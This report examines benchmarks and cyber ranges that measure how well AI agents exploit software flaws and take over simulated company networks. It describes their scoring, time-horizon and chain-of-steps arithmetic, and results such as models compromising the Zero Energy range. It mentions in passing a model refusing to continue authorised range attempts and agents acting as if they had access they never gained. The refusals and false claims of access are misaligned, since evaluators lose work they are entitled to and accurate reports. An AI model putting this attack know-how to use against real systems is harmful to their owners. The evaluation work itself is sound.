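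With a two-hour limit per task, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210. The official scores are 157 and 120 because they exclude captures where the judge concluded that the agent hadn't used the assigned bug. Often the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the flag counts are arguably the better measure of danger. The official scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know how serious a particular bug is.

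The judges were fairly reliable. On 58 attempts that people also checked, a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the human verdict every time, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's attempts, so the score of 157 may be slightly too high.

These scores are for software with its standard defences switched off. Such defences include randomising where a program's code and data sit in memory, which makes them harder for an attacker to find. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

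*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that more time also helped Mythos Preview, which reached 204 successes with six hours per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes.

The maximum achievable score on ExploitGym is unknown, because some tasks have no reference solution and some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a bug unexploitable. They may sometimes have been right, but stopping scores zero even when the judgment is correct, as it does in a CTF.

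A related benchmark, ExploitBench, gives partial credit instead. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes its five stages, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. Mythos Preview completed all five on 18 of 41 browser bugs. None of the publicly available models completed all five on any bug, although most could at least cause a crash.

### The test on 300 servers

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models and found that AI agents achieved success rates of up to 69.3% against 300 servers. Tech Times, which reported the result in June 2026 in *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test*, correctly warns that this isn't a real-world breach rate.

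The 300 servers contain only 30 different vulnerabilities. Luo and colleagues put each vulnerable service on ten servers, alongside different combinations of decoys, which were services with no known flaws. Half of the servers had one decoy and half had three. The agent received only the server's address and had to gain a shell, which would let it run commands on the machine. It had three attempts of up to about 40 minutes or 40 steps each, and one success was enough.

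Gemini 3 Pro got the top score, on the servers with one decoy. Increasing the number of decoys made little difference, as the average success rate across the 19 models was 38.9% with one decoy and 36.2% with three. (Luo and colleagues describe the gap as 7.3%, which is the relative difference.) Scanning a server with four services is quick, so this result is weak evidence of how well the models would search a company network with hundreds of machines.

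The agents could also use Metasploit, a standard security tool with a large library of ready-made attacks. Gemini 3 Pro exploited a flaw announced after its training data ended, and Luo and colleagues treat the flaw as unknown to the model. But Metasploit already had an attack for it, so the model only had to recognise the service and choose the right attack. Human attackers use the same tools, so this is a realistic skill, but it is very different from discovering a new flaw.

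The study therefore belongs with the single-bug datasets, although its agents had to search more than those in CyberGym. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest 2026 models might score higher. Luo and colleagues stress that they measured access to a single machine and a damaging attack would usually need further steps.

### What real bugs add, and what is still missing

Single-bug datasets avoid some of the weaknesses of CTFs. The flaws come from real software and were not designed to be fun or solvable in a weekend, and the code around them is large and untidy. Some datasets also measure how well ordinary defences work and whether an agent can repair the flaws it finds. Compared with a good CTF score, a good score on these datasets is therefore better evidence that a model could help a developer or an attacker with a specific flaw in real software.

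Like CTFs, though, these datasets test separate skills rather than a whole intrusion, as Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. The datasets' creators have already chosen the target and the kind of goal, such as a crash or a captured flag, so the agent doesn't have to decide which of several machines to attack or whether a file it has found will be useful later.

Each task also starts afresh, so a password stolen in one CVE-Bench application is useless in the next, whereas in a company it might give access to a dozen other systems. An ExploitGym agent that breaks its target can ask for a clean copy and try again, but crashing a company's server could alert the people defending it.

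## What makes a hacking task long-horizon

A hacking task is long-horizon if it has many stages that depend on one another, so that the agent needs the result of one stage to attempt the next and early choices affect what is possible later. Taking an expert many hours or the agent many actions is not enough to make a task long-horizon. People tend to treat all three as the same thing because tasks with many dependent stages often take many hours and actions too.

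### Hours, actions and stages

Some invented tasks illustrate the difference:

| Task | Expert time | Agent's actions | Dependent stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out how one heavily disguised program checks a password | 8 hours | dozens | few |
| Find the four-digit PIN that opens a practice file | 10 minutes | 1 to 10,000 | one |
| Use a password from one machine to reach a second, and a key from there to reach a third | 40 minutes | about 15 | three |

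The eight-hour puzzle is long mainly when measured by the time an expert needs. The program never changes, so an analyst who tries a wrong idea loses only some time. A model that recognises how the program is disguised might finish in minutes.

The chain of machines would take an expert less than an hour, but it has the structure of an intrusion. The agent has to notice the password, work out where else it might be valid, and keep track of which machine each discovery came from. If the agent breaks the first machine before finding the password, it can't reach the other two. This example has only three stages, and an attack on a company could have dozens.

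The number of actions depends heavily on how the agent works. One agent might try the PINs one at a time, while another writes a short program that tries them all with a single command. The number of stages is more closely tied to the task, but it also depends on how finely the designers divide the work, as with DeepRed's checkpoints.

More stages don't always make a task harder. AISI has a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the 7-step attack in 3. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the difference, but no earlier model had completed the 7-step attack.

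How a model compares with others can also depend on which kind of length a test emphasises. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on self-contained hacking tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. The gap is small, since the two Claude models came out three months apart, but it suggests that skill at separate tasks doesn't fully carry over to connected ones.

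### AISI's cyber time horizons

Expert time is the easiest measure of task length to compare across very different tasks, and AISI uses it to track progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it completes at a chosen success rate, regardless of how long the model takes.

The method comes from METR, a research organisation that tests models mainly on software tasks. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. If a model has even odds on one-hour tasks and its odds halve with each doubling, its odds are 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and 4 to 1 at 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon is then an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close to this, at 59 and 15 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that 80%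 horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models.

AISI applies the method to its suite of self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

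In November 2025, AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. The later estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

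Other estimates of the pace are similar. AISI used METR's software results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with two million tokens per task.

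The tasks in AISI's suite are too short to measure the strongest models' time horizons. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost never fail the six tasks of eight hours or more. The results would look much the same whether their 80% horizon was 15 hours or 150.

A higher token limit would lengthen the measured horizons and make failures even rarer. It would be affordable, since runs with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60.

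The expert times are uncertain too. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. Other researchers use first-solve times from contests, which record the fastest team instead of a typical expert. If these times are half what a typical expert needs, the measured horizon will also be half as long as it should be. Peters (2025) used first-solve times in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* and accepts that this may partly explain why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

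Even with perfect timings, doubling the expert time may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. Human time predicted difficulty for AI well overall, but difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the difficulty of hacking tasks also levels off over some range of times, progress would look unusually fast while models were passing through that range.

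### The arithmetic of a chain

Expert time also leaves out how the parts of a task depend on one another. The simplest model of this dependence is a chain in which the agent gets one try at each step, must complete them all, and has the same chance of success at each step whatever happened before. If that chance is *p*, the agent completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*:

| Success rate per step | 7 steps | 32 steps |
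|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 3% |
| 95% | 70% | 19% |
| 99% | 93% | 72% |

An agent needs a success rate of 97.9% per step to complete half of all 32-step chains. An improvement from 95% to 99% per step would be easy to miss in a test of single steps, but it nearly quadruples the success rate on the chain. Steady progress on short tasks can therefore look like a sudden jump on long ones.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses a continuous version of this model to explain METR's results. If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, then doubling the task's length squares the agent's chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would therefore complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Under this model, the agent's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon,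 and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long.

### Retries, other routes and correlated failures

Real agents can often retry a failed step. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its tries at each step. With one try per step, it completes a 32-step chain less than once in a thousand runs. With two independent tries, its success rate per step rises to 96% and it completes the chain 27% of the time. With three, its success rate per step is 99.2% and it completes the chain 77% of the time.

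Retries only help if the agent notices the failure and can still try again, which may not be possible after it locks an account or crashes a server. They also don't help much if the agent repeats the same mistaken idea.

A network may also have more than one route to the goal. If an agent can try two separate 32-step routes with a 95% success rate per step, its chance of completing at least one is 35%, compared with 19% for a single route. The benefit is smaller if both routes pass through the same machine, since one failure there could block both.

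Failures at different steps also tend to occur in the same runs. In an extreme case, an agent misunderstands the network at the start of 5% of its runs, fails every step in those runs, and completes every step in the others. Its success rate is 95% at each step, as in the table, but it completes the whole chain 95% of the time, instead of the 19% expected if failures were independent.

Repeated attempts help less when their outcomes are correlated. Ten independent attempts at a chain with a 19% success rate would have an 88% chance of at least one success. But if the agent lacks a necessary skill, it may fail all ten for the same reason. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

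The risk of failure may also change as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a model that allowed for this, and the failure rate appeared to fall. Because of this result, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If the failure rate does fall, an agent that gets through the early part of an intrusion has a better chance of finishing it than the chain model predicts.

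Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails 1% of steps in half of its tasks and 20% of steps in the other half, and neither rate changes during a task. It completes 51% of 10-step tasks overall. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 26% of 20-step tasks (51% squared), but it actually completes 41%, nearly all of them easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

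Running each task twice helps to tell the explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant, completing a 10-step task twice is as likely as completing an equally difficult 20-step task once. In this example, each happens 41% of the time. Zhao made this kind of comparison with METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling failure rate in any model. For the five strongest models in an older release, two runs both succeeded more often than a constant or falling rate would predict. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

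This may mean that errors build up during a task, or that longer tasks are harder per minute than shorter ones. Zhao points out that researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to tell which. The analysis is weak evidence about how agents fail during an intrusion, because it depends on assumptions that the data can't verify and METR's tasks are mostly about software.

### Attack trees and CyScenarioBench

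An attack tree is a diagram of the ways to reach a goal and the conditions each one requires. Suppose the goal is to read a payroll database. One branch uses the administrator's account, which requires a password stored on a particular workstation. Another goes through a backup server, which is reachable only from the accounts department's network. An attacker who has neither the password nor access to that network has to decide which to pursue first, and may have to switch to the other later.

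Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark that uses attack trees to test models at three levels:

- Task: a single skill, such as writing a piece of code.
- Path: a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree, which requires planning and memory.
- Campaign: a full simulated attack with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertainty.

In the payroll example, a task might be to find the password in a file the model already has. A path would be to get from the workstation to the database, and in a campaign the model would also have to choose the branch. Comparing the levels can help explain a failure. If a model can do every task but not the path, it probably has trouble connecting the tasks. If it can follow each path but fails the campaign, it may be choosing badly.

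To create a scenario, Irregular studies a real incident and works out what the attackers decided and under what conditions. It turns these decisions into an attack tree and builds a new network to match. Some scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled, or meeting recordings from which the model has to extract a password.

Irregular records how a model fails as well as whether it fails. A model may lose track of what it was doing, take the wrong branch, persist with a plan that isn't working, or act as if it had access it never gained. These failures would all appear in a CTF score only as a missing flag.

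Irregular also measures how far a model's choices depart from the best ones, which requires the designers to know what those are. A model that finds a different route could score worse than it deserves, as with checkpoints taken from a single writeup. Irregular acknowledges that its measurements of how errors accumulate are still coarse. It keeps the scenarios private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check them.

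### SOLVE and SOLVE+

Timing experts is expensive, especially for an operation that might take weeks. Irregular therefore also rates difficulty by judgement, using a detailed scoring guide. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* sets out the original version, which covers challenges about finding and exploiting flaws in code. A judge who knows the solution rates how hard it is to read the code, find the flaw and exploit it, and how much specialist knowledge this takes. A formula combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 10.

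Irregular tested SOLVE on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF, an Australian contest, in 2023. The scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in first-solve times, both on logarithmic scales. This is a good result, since solve counts and first-solve times explained only 88% of each other's variation. But the sample was small, Irregular selected it, and a few challenges were clear outliers.

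Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the system to whole operations, partly because the strongest models reportedly now solve practically all of Cybench. It keeps vulnerability research and exploit development and adds four other capabilities:

- reconnaissance;
- operational security, which means avoiding detection;
- social engineering, which means manipulating people;
- planning and orchestration.

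Judges rate each step of an operation on every capability except planning. If the ratings are *c₁* to *cₙ*, the score for the step is

ln(e^*c₁* + e^*c₂* + … + e^*cₙ* − (*n* − 1))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. A capability that the step doesn't require is rated 0, so it contributes e⁰ = 1, and the subtraction prevents these 1s from raising the score.

Suppose a step is rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection. If we leave out the unused capabilities, the sum is 20.086 + 6.686 − 1 = 25.772, and its logarithm is about 3.2. If both ratings are 3.0, the sum is 20.086 + 20.086 − 1 = 39.172, and its logarithm is about 3.7. The hardest part of a step therefore largely determines its score, and a second part that is just as hard adds only about 0.7.

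Irregular scores the whole operation by combining the step scores with the same formula and adding one-fifth of a single planning rating. Planning can therefore add at most two points, which Irregular describes as its best current estimate.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step exercise published by the research organisation MITRE. It is based on the methods of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest steps are moving to a second machine, rated 3.4, and collecting and removing data from the first, rated 3.0. The total score is 5.4. The planning rating of 4.2 contributes 0.84 points of that, which leaves about 4.6 for the ten steps combined, about 1.2 more than the hardest step alone.

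Irregular considers tasks that score below 4 to be within a newcomer's ability and tasks that score from 4 to 6.9 to require an experienced researcher. By this standard, a newcomer could complete each step of the APT29 exercise separately but not the whole operation.

The formula adds little for length. Thirty-two steps that each score 3.0 combine to 6.4, less than a single step that scores 7.0. Whether the steps depend on one another doesn't change this score, because dependence affects only the planning rating. This may be reasonable for a person who rarely gets an easy step wrong, but an agent that fails 5% of easy steps and can't retry would complete only 19% of 32-step chains.

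In an earlier notice about SOLVE+, Irregular itself warned that the combined score "may be misleading" and recommended looking at the separate ratings.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

SOLVE+ scores and expert times both measure how hard a task is for people. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that difficulty for people is a useful guide to difficulty for models, at least on software tasks. Irregular found that SOLVE scores matched human results well, but this doesn't show that the scores predict model results, and Irregular acknowledges that the two could diverge.

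RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without security expertise can now use AI agents to solve every challenge in a set of CTF challenges. In 2025, both novices and technically skilled people found these challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and a chatbot. So a model may be well able to solve a task that is very hard for people. The result doesn't show that the hardest tasks for models differ from the hardest tasks for people, though, because models may have become able to solve tasks in much the same order as people do.

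Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI agents seem most likely to differ on long tasks. Hours of reading a disguised program tire a person but not a model. But a person is unlikely to forget having stolen an administrator's password, while an agent may lose track of it once its record of the attempt grows too long. Comparing SOLVE+ step scores with how often agents complete each step would help test this. If agents often fail at low-scoring steps that require something they found much earlier, the scores are missing an important part of the difficulty.

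Human ratings would still be useful in that case for estimating how much a model helps its user. A model that completes an expert-level step lets a novice do something they couldn't do alone, even if the step was easy for the model.

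## How AI agents perform in multi-stage cyber ranges

A cyber range is an isolated network of machines built for practising attacks and defence, so it can test the connected steps that CTF challenges and single-bug tasks leave out. Results so far vary widely. In late 2026, one model compromised a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. A leading model from earlier that year took over less than a third of the target machines in a different set of networks. The models differ, and the ranges also differ in where the agent starts, how long it has and what counts as success.

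### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The designers planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a sequence, so there is always a way to continue. The network has no human defenders or defensive software, and agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

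In Cooling Tower, the 7-step industrial range, the agent also has to get through ordinary office-type computers to reach the industrial equipment.

The first three rows below come from AISI, a later AISI update and Digital Watch. The figures for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and the strongest US models come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

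| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | 22 for the first version |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | not reported |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | none reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest US models, summer 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

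In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged about 18 steps in the other seven, for an overall average of 22.

These averages are higher than the simple chain model predicts. Under that model, an agent that finished 30% of its attempts would average about 18 steps, but the observed average was 22. Kimi K3, which finished 10%, would average 12 but actually averaged 17. Ten attempts per model are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that agents get through the early steps fairly reliably and then get stuck at a few hard ones.

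In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a stall has at least two possible explanations. The model may lack the hacking skill for that step, or it may be unable to keep planning and acting over such a long attack.

The small number of attempts also makes it hard to compare versions of a model. If the versions of Mythos Preview that AISI reported on in April and May both had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The results on Cooling Tower are stronger evidence of improvement, since the first version couldn't complete it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 went from 2 successes to 3, a difference of one attempt that AISI doesn't explain.

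The first version's failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck among the ordinary computers. A hard stage early in a range can prevent testers from seeing what an agent could do in later stages.

By August, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones. Moonshot AI had planned to release Kimi K3's weights. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it access and tells it to.

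### What a larger token budget buys

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt at its ranges, 40 times the limit it uses to estimate time horizons. Long attacks use tokens quickly, partly because an agent has to reread much of the record of its earlier steps before each command.

In AISI's tests, models completed more steps on average as their token budget grew, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. According to AISI, recent models gain the most from larger budgets. A test with a small budget therefore understates the abilities of the newest models more than those of older ones, and makes progress look slower than it is.

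There is less evidence for larger token budgets. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 with up to 100 million. AISI didn't test GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet beyond 10 million tokens. Their scores might have risen with more tokens, although probably no model of their generation would have finished.

An attempt with 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimates the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore cost as much as one with Opus. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the extra attempts won't help if they all stall at the same step.

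### AgentCyberRange

The Last Ones is private, so other researchers can't run it. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University built AgentCyberRange as an open alternative, with separate tests for breaking into a website and spreading through a network.

The web test uses 15 real applications, including WordPress and the forum software phpBB, with 110 vulnerabilities between them. Of these, 56 were publicly known and 18 were undisclosed flaws in the real software. The researchers added the other 36, often in places an agent can reach only after logging in or using the site in a particular way. The agent gets the site's address and must find as many flaws as it can.

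The network test, called post-exploitation, has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The agent gets only the address of an entry point. It has to break in there, then take over as many machines as possible. Only 43 of the machines lie on an attack route, and the other 113 are decoys. Some networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake services that expose intruders. In some, another AI agent defends the network, reacting to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. Some machines restart periodically, so an agent that hasn't prepared a way back in loses its access.

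Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts each. Each attempt was limited to two hours and to 150 actions for a website or 500 for a network. The table shows the average share of targets that an agent captured per attempt and the share it captured in at least one of its three attempts.

| Model and scaffold | Web, average | Web, at least once | Network, average | Network, at least once | Minutes per network attempt |
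|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 92 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% | 81 |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% | 111 |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% | 104 |

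The network percentages are consistent with a total of 41 targets, slightly fewer than the 43 machines on the attack routes, so GPT-5.5 probably captured about 13 targets per round of eight networks. The best agents captured almost everything in some networks but got no further than the entry point in others.

GPT-5.5's lead is large, but the other scores are less certain than they look. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 attempts, which the researchers left out of its network score. With three attempts at each of eight networks, that could be half of its 24 attempts. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-2.6 averaged more than 100 of the 120 minutes allowed, so the time limit probably ended many of their attempts. Under this limit, a model running on slower servers would score lower than an equally skilled model on faster ones.

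### Hints, and where the agents got lost

Liu and colleagues repeated both tests with hints. For websites, they first told the agents which pages had flaws, and then also what kind of flaw each page had. GPT-5.5's average rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. Most of the benefit came from knowing the pages, which raised one agent's score by nearly 22 percentage points.

Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from a site's front page, but only 11% of those six away. The agents mostly tried the obvious pages without reaching the deeper parts of the site, so their failures don't show whether they could have exploited the flaws there.

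A map of the machines in the networks did little to help several of the agents. Telling agents what the flaws were and where to look for passwords and other weaknesses helped more, and raised the average share of targets GPT-5.5 captured from 31.7% to 46.3%. Even with these hints, an agent still had to carry out the attack in order and within two hours.

The agents made several kinds of mistakes in the networks:

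- They spent a lot of effort on machines that had nothing to exploit. A human tester would look at what each machine does, and at which passwords are already available, before deciding where to spend time.
- They didn't search thoroughly after breaking in. In one network, agents took over the company's internal wiki but failed to look through it properly for passwords. One of those passwords would have given access to the company's source code, which contained the way to the next machine. All six agents failed here, and so did PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing.
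- They were inconsistent. In one attempt GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made attack on a service and failed, while in another it wrote its own attack and got in.
- They were noisy. They repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs.

But the agents also did things that don't count toward the score. When antivirus software deleted a file that gave an agent its access, the agent could alter the file and regain access. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a widely used program for building AI image workflows, but earned no credit because the flaw wasn't on the list of 110.

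In one of the more successful attempts, GPT-5.5 found a password on the first machine it captured, used it to take over a machine in the next section of the network, and reached a third section from there. It stopped one machine short because it didn't find the credentials it needed. The attempt counts as incomplete, but it looks much more like an intrusion than anything in a CTF benchmark does.

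### Practice machines and a real cloud platform

The term "cyber range" also covers much smaller exercises. CAIBench, a collection of tests by Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, includes ten ranges with 14 challenges, taken from public sources such as VulnHub, which offers deliberately vulnerable machines for practice. The listed techniques include guessing passwords, exploiting a website and gaining administrator rights, but not moving to a second machine.

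GPT-5 completed six of the ten ranges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a model called alias1 each completed five, and alias0 completed three. Researchers at Alias Robotics, which makes alias1 and alias0, ran the test with the company's own scaffold. This could have favoured its models, although neither came first. Solutions to these machines are public, so the agents may have seen them.

All of these models date from 2025, before any model had finished The Last Ones. A score of 60% on CAIBench's ranges is therefore poor evidence that a model can take over a company network, and is closer to a score on a set of hard CTF challenges.

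AISI has also tested agents on a real system. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. The staging copy, a separate version for testing changes, contained no real data but had the same defences as the live platform. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher shouldn't be able to see.

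One model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user get into other users' work without those users having to do anything. The attack cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the flaw.

Nobody planted this attack, so the model had no guarantee that a solution existed, as a CTF player does. The case shows that a model can find such a chain, but AISI doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. AISI ran some agents without supervision and had a security researcher direct others. Agents in both groups found the misconfiguration behind the attack.

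The £150 also excludes the engineers' time. AISI tried a simpler method too, in which a model only read the platform's source code. This method produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so the method took the most human time even though it was the easiest to set up.

### Zero Energy

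AISI warned in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. Its newest range, Zero Energy, is meant to solve this problem. It simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range's network, which has three separate systems of Windows accounts, for ordinary business, administration and research. Administrators use a dedicated computer, internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and security software on the machines looks for attacks. The agent starts on its own computer with a connection to the network but no login. It has to obtain a scrambled copy of the password of the research system's main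 administrator. AISI planted no route to the goal, unlike in The Last Ones.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it completed, and a technical fault ended another attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models clearly differ, although 12 successes out of 12 would be plausible even if the true success rate were about 80%.

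GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

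The models had no planted route to follow, so they formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools. AISI says it hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

However, an error in the network's router gave the models an unintended advantage. They could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI plans to correct the error and test agents from both outside and inside the network.

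The error makes the result weaker evidence that the models could break in from the internet. It matters less for a comparison with The Last Ones, where agents also start inside the network, by design. It also does not easily explain the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same advantage.

Several other features made the network easier to attack than a well-run company's. No people were watching it. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Attackers commonly use stolen credentials to move through Windows networks. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Their absence could make an attack easier or harder, since old systems give an attacker more ways in but also more places to waste time.

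Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, reports that the model had no success against "fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with AISI's conclusion. However, the two organisations tested different systems and may not mean the same thing by "hardened". Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of its separate network-attack challenges, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved 94%. That six-point gap does little to predict the difference on Zero Energy, where one model always succeeded and the other always failed.

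AISI hasn't yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models, so there is no comparison with rivals such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why one range falls and another holds

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better on The Last Ones than any other model AISI had tested at that point. A few months later it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The main features of the ranges help to explain results like this:

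| | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange networks | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Inside the network | Address of an entry point | Outside, with unintended access to internal machines |
| Route | Planted, 32 steps | Planted, among 113 decoys | None planted |
| Limit or typical use | 100 million tokens | 500 actions and 2 hours | Median of 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra |
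| Defences | None | Antivirus, honeypots and an AI defender in some networks | Strong settings and protective software, but no people |
| Success | All 32 steps | Share of target machines captured | One administrator's password data |
| Best result | 7 of 10 attempts | 31.7% on average | 12 of 12 attempts |

The way a range is scored can make very different performances look alike. GPT-5.5 scored 30% on The Last Ones by taking over the whole network in three attempts out of ten. It also captured 31.7% of the targets in AgentCyberRange, which it could have done without taking over any network completely. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it would score 50% if AISI reported the share of steps completed instead.

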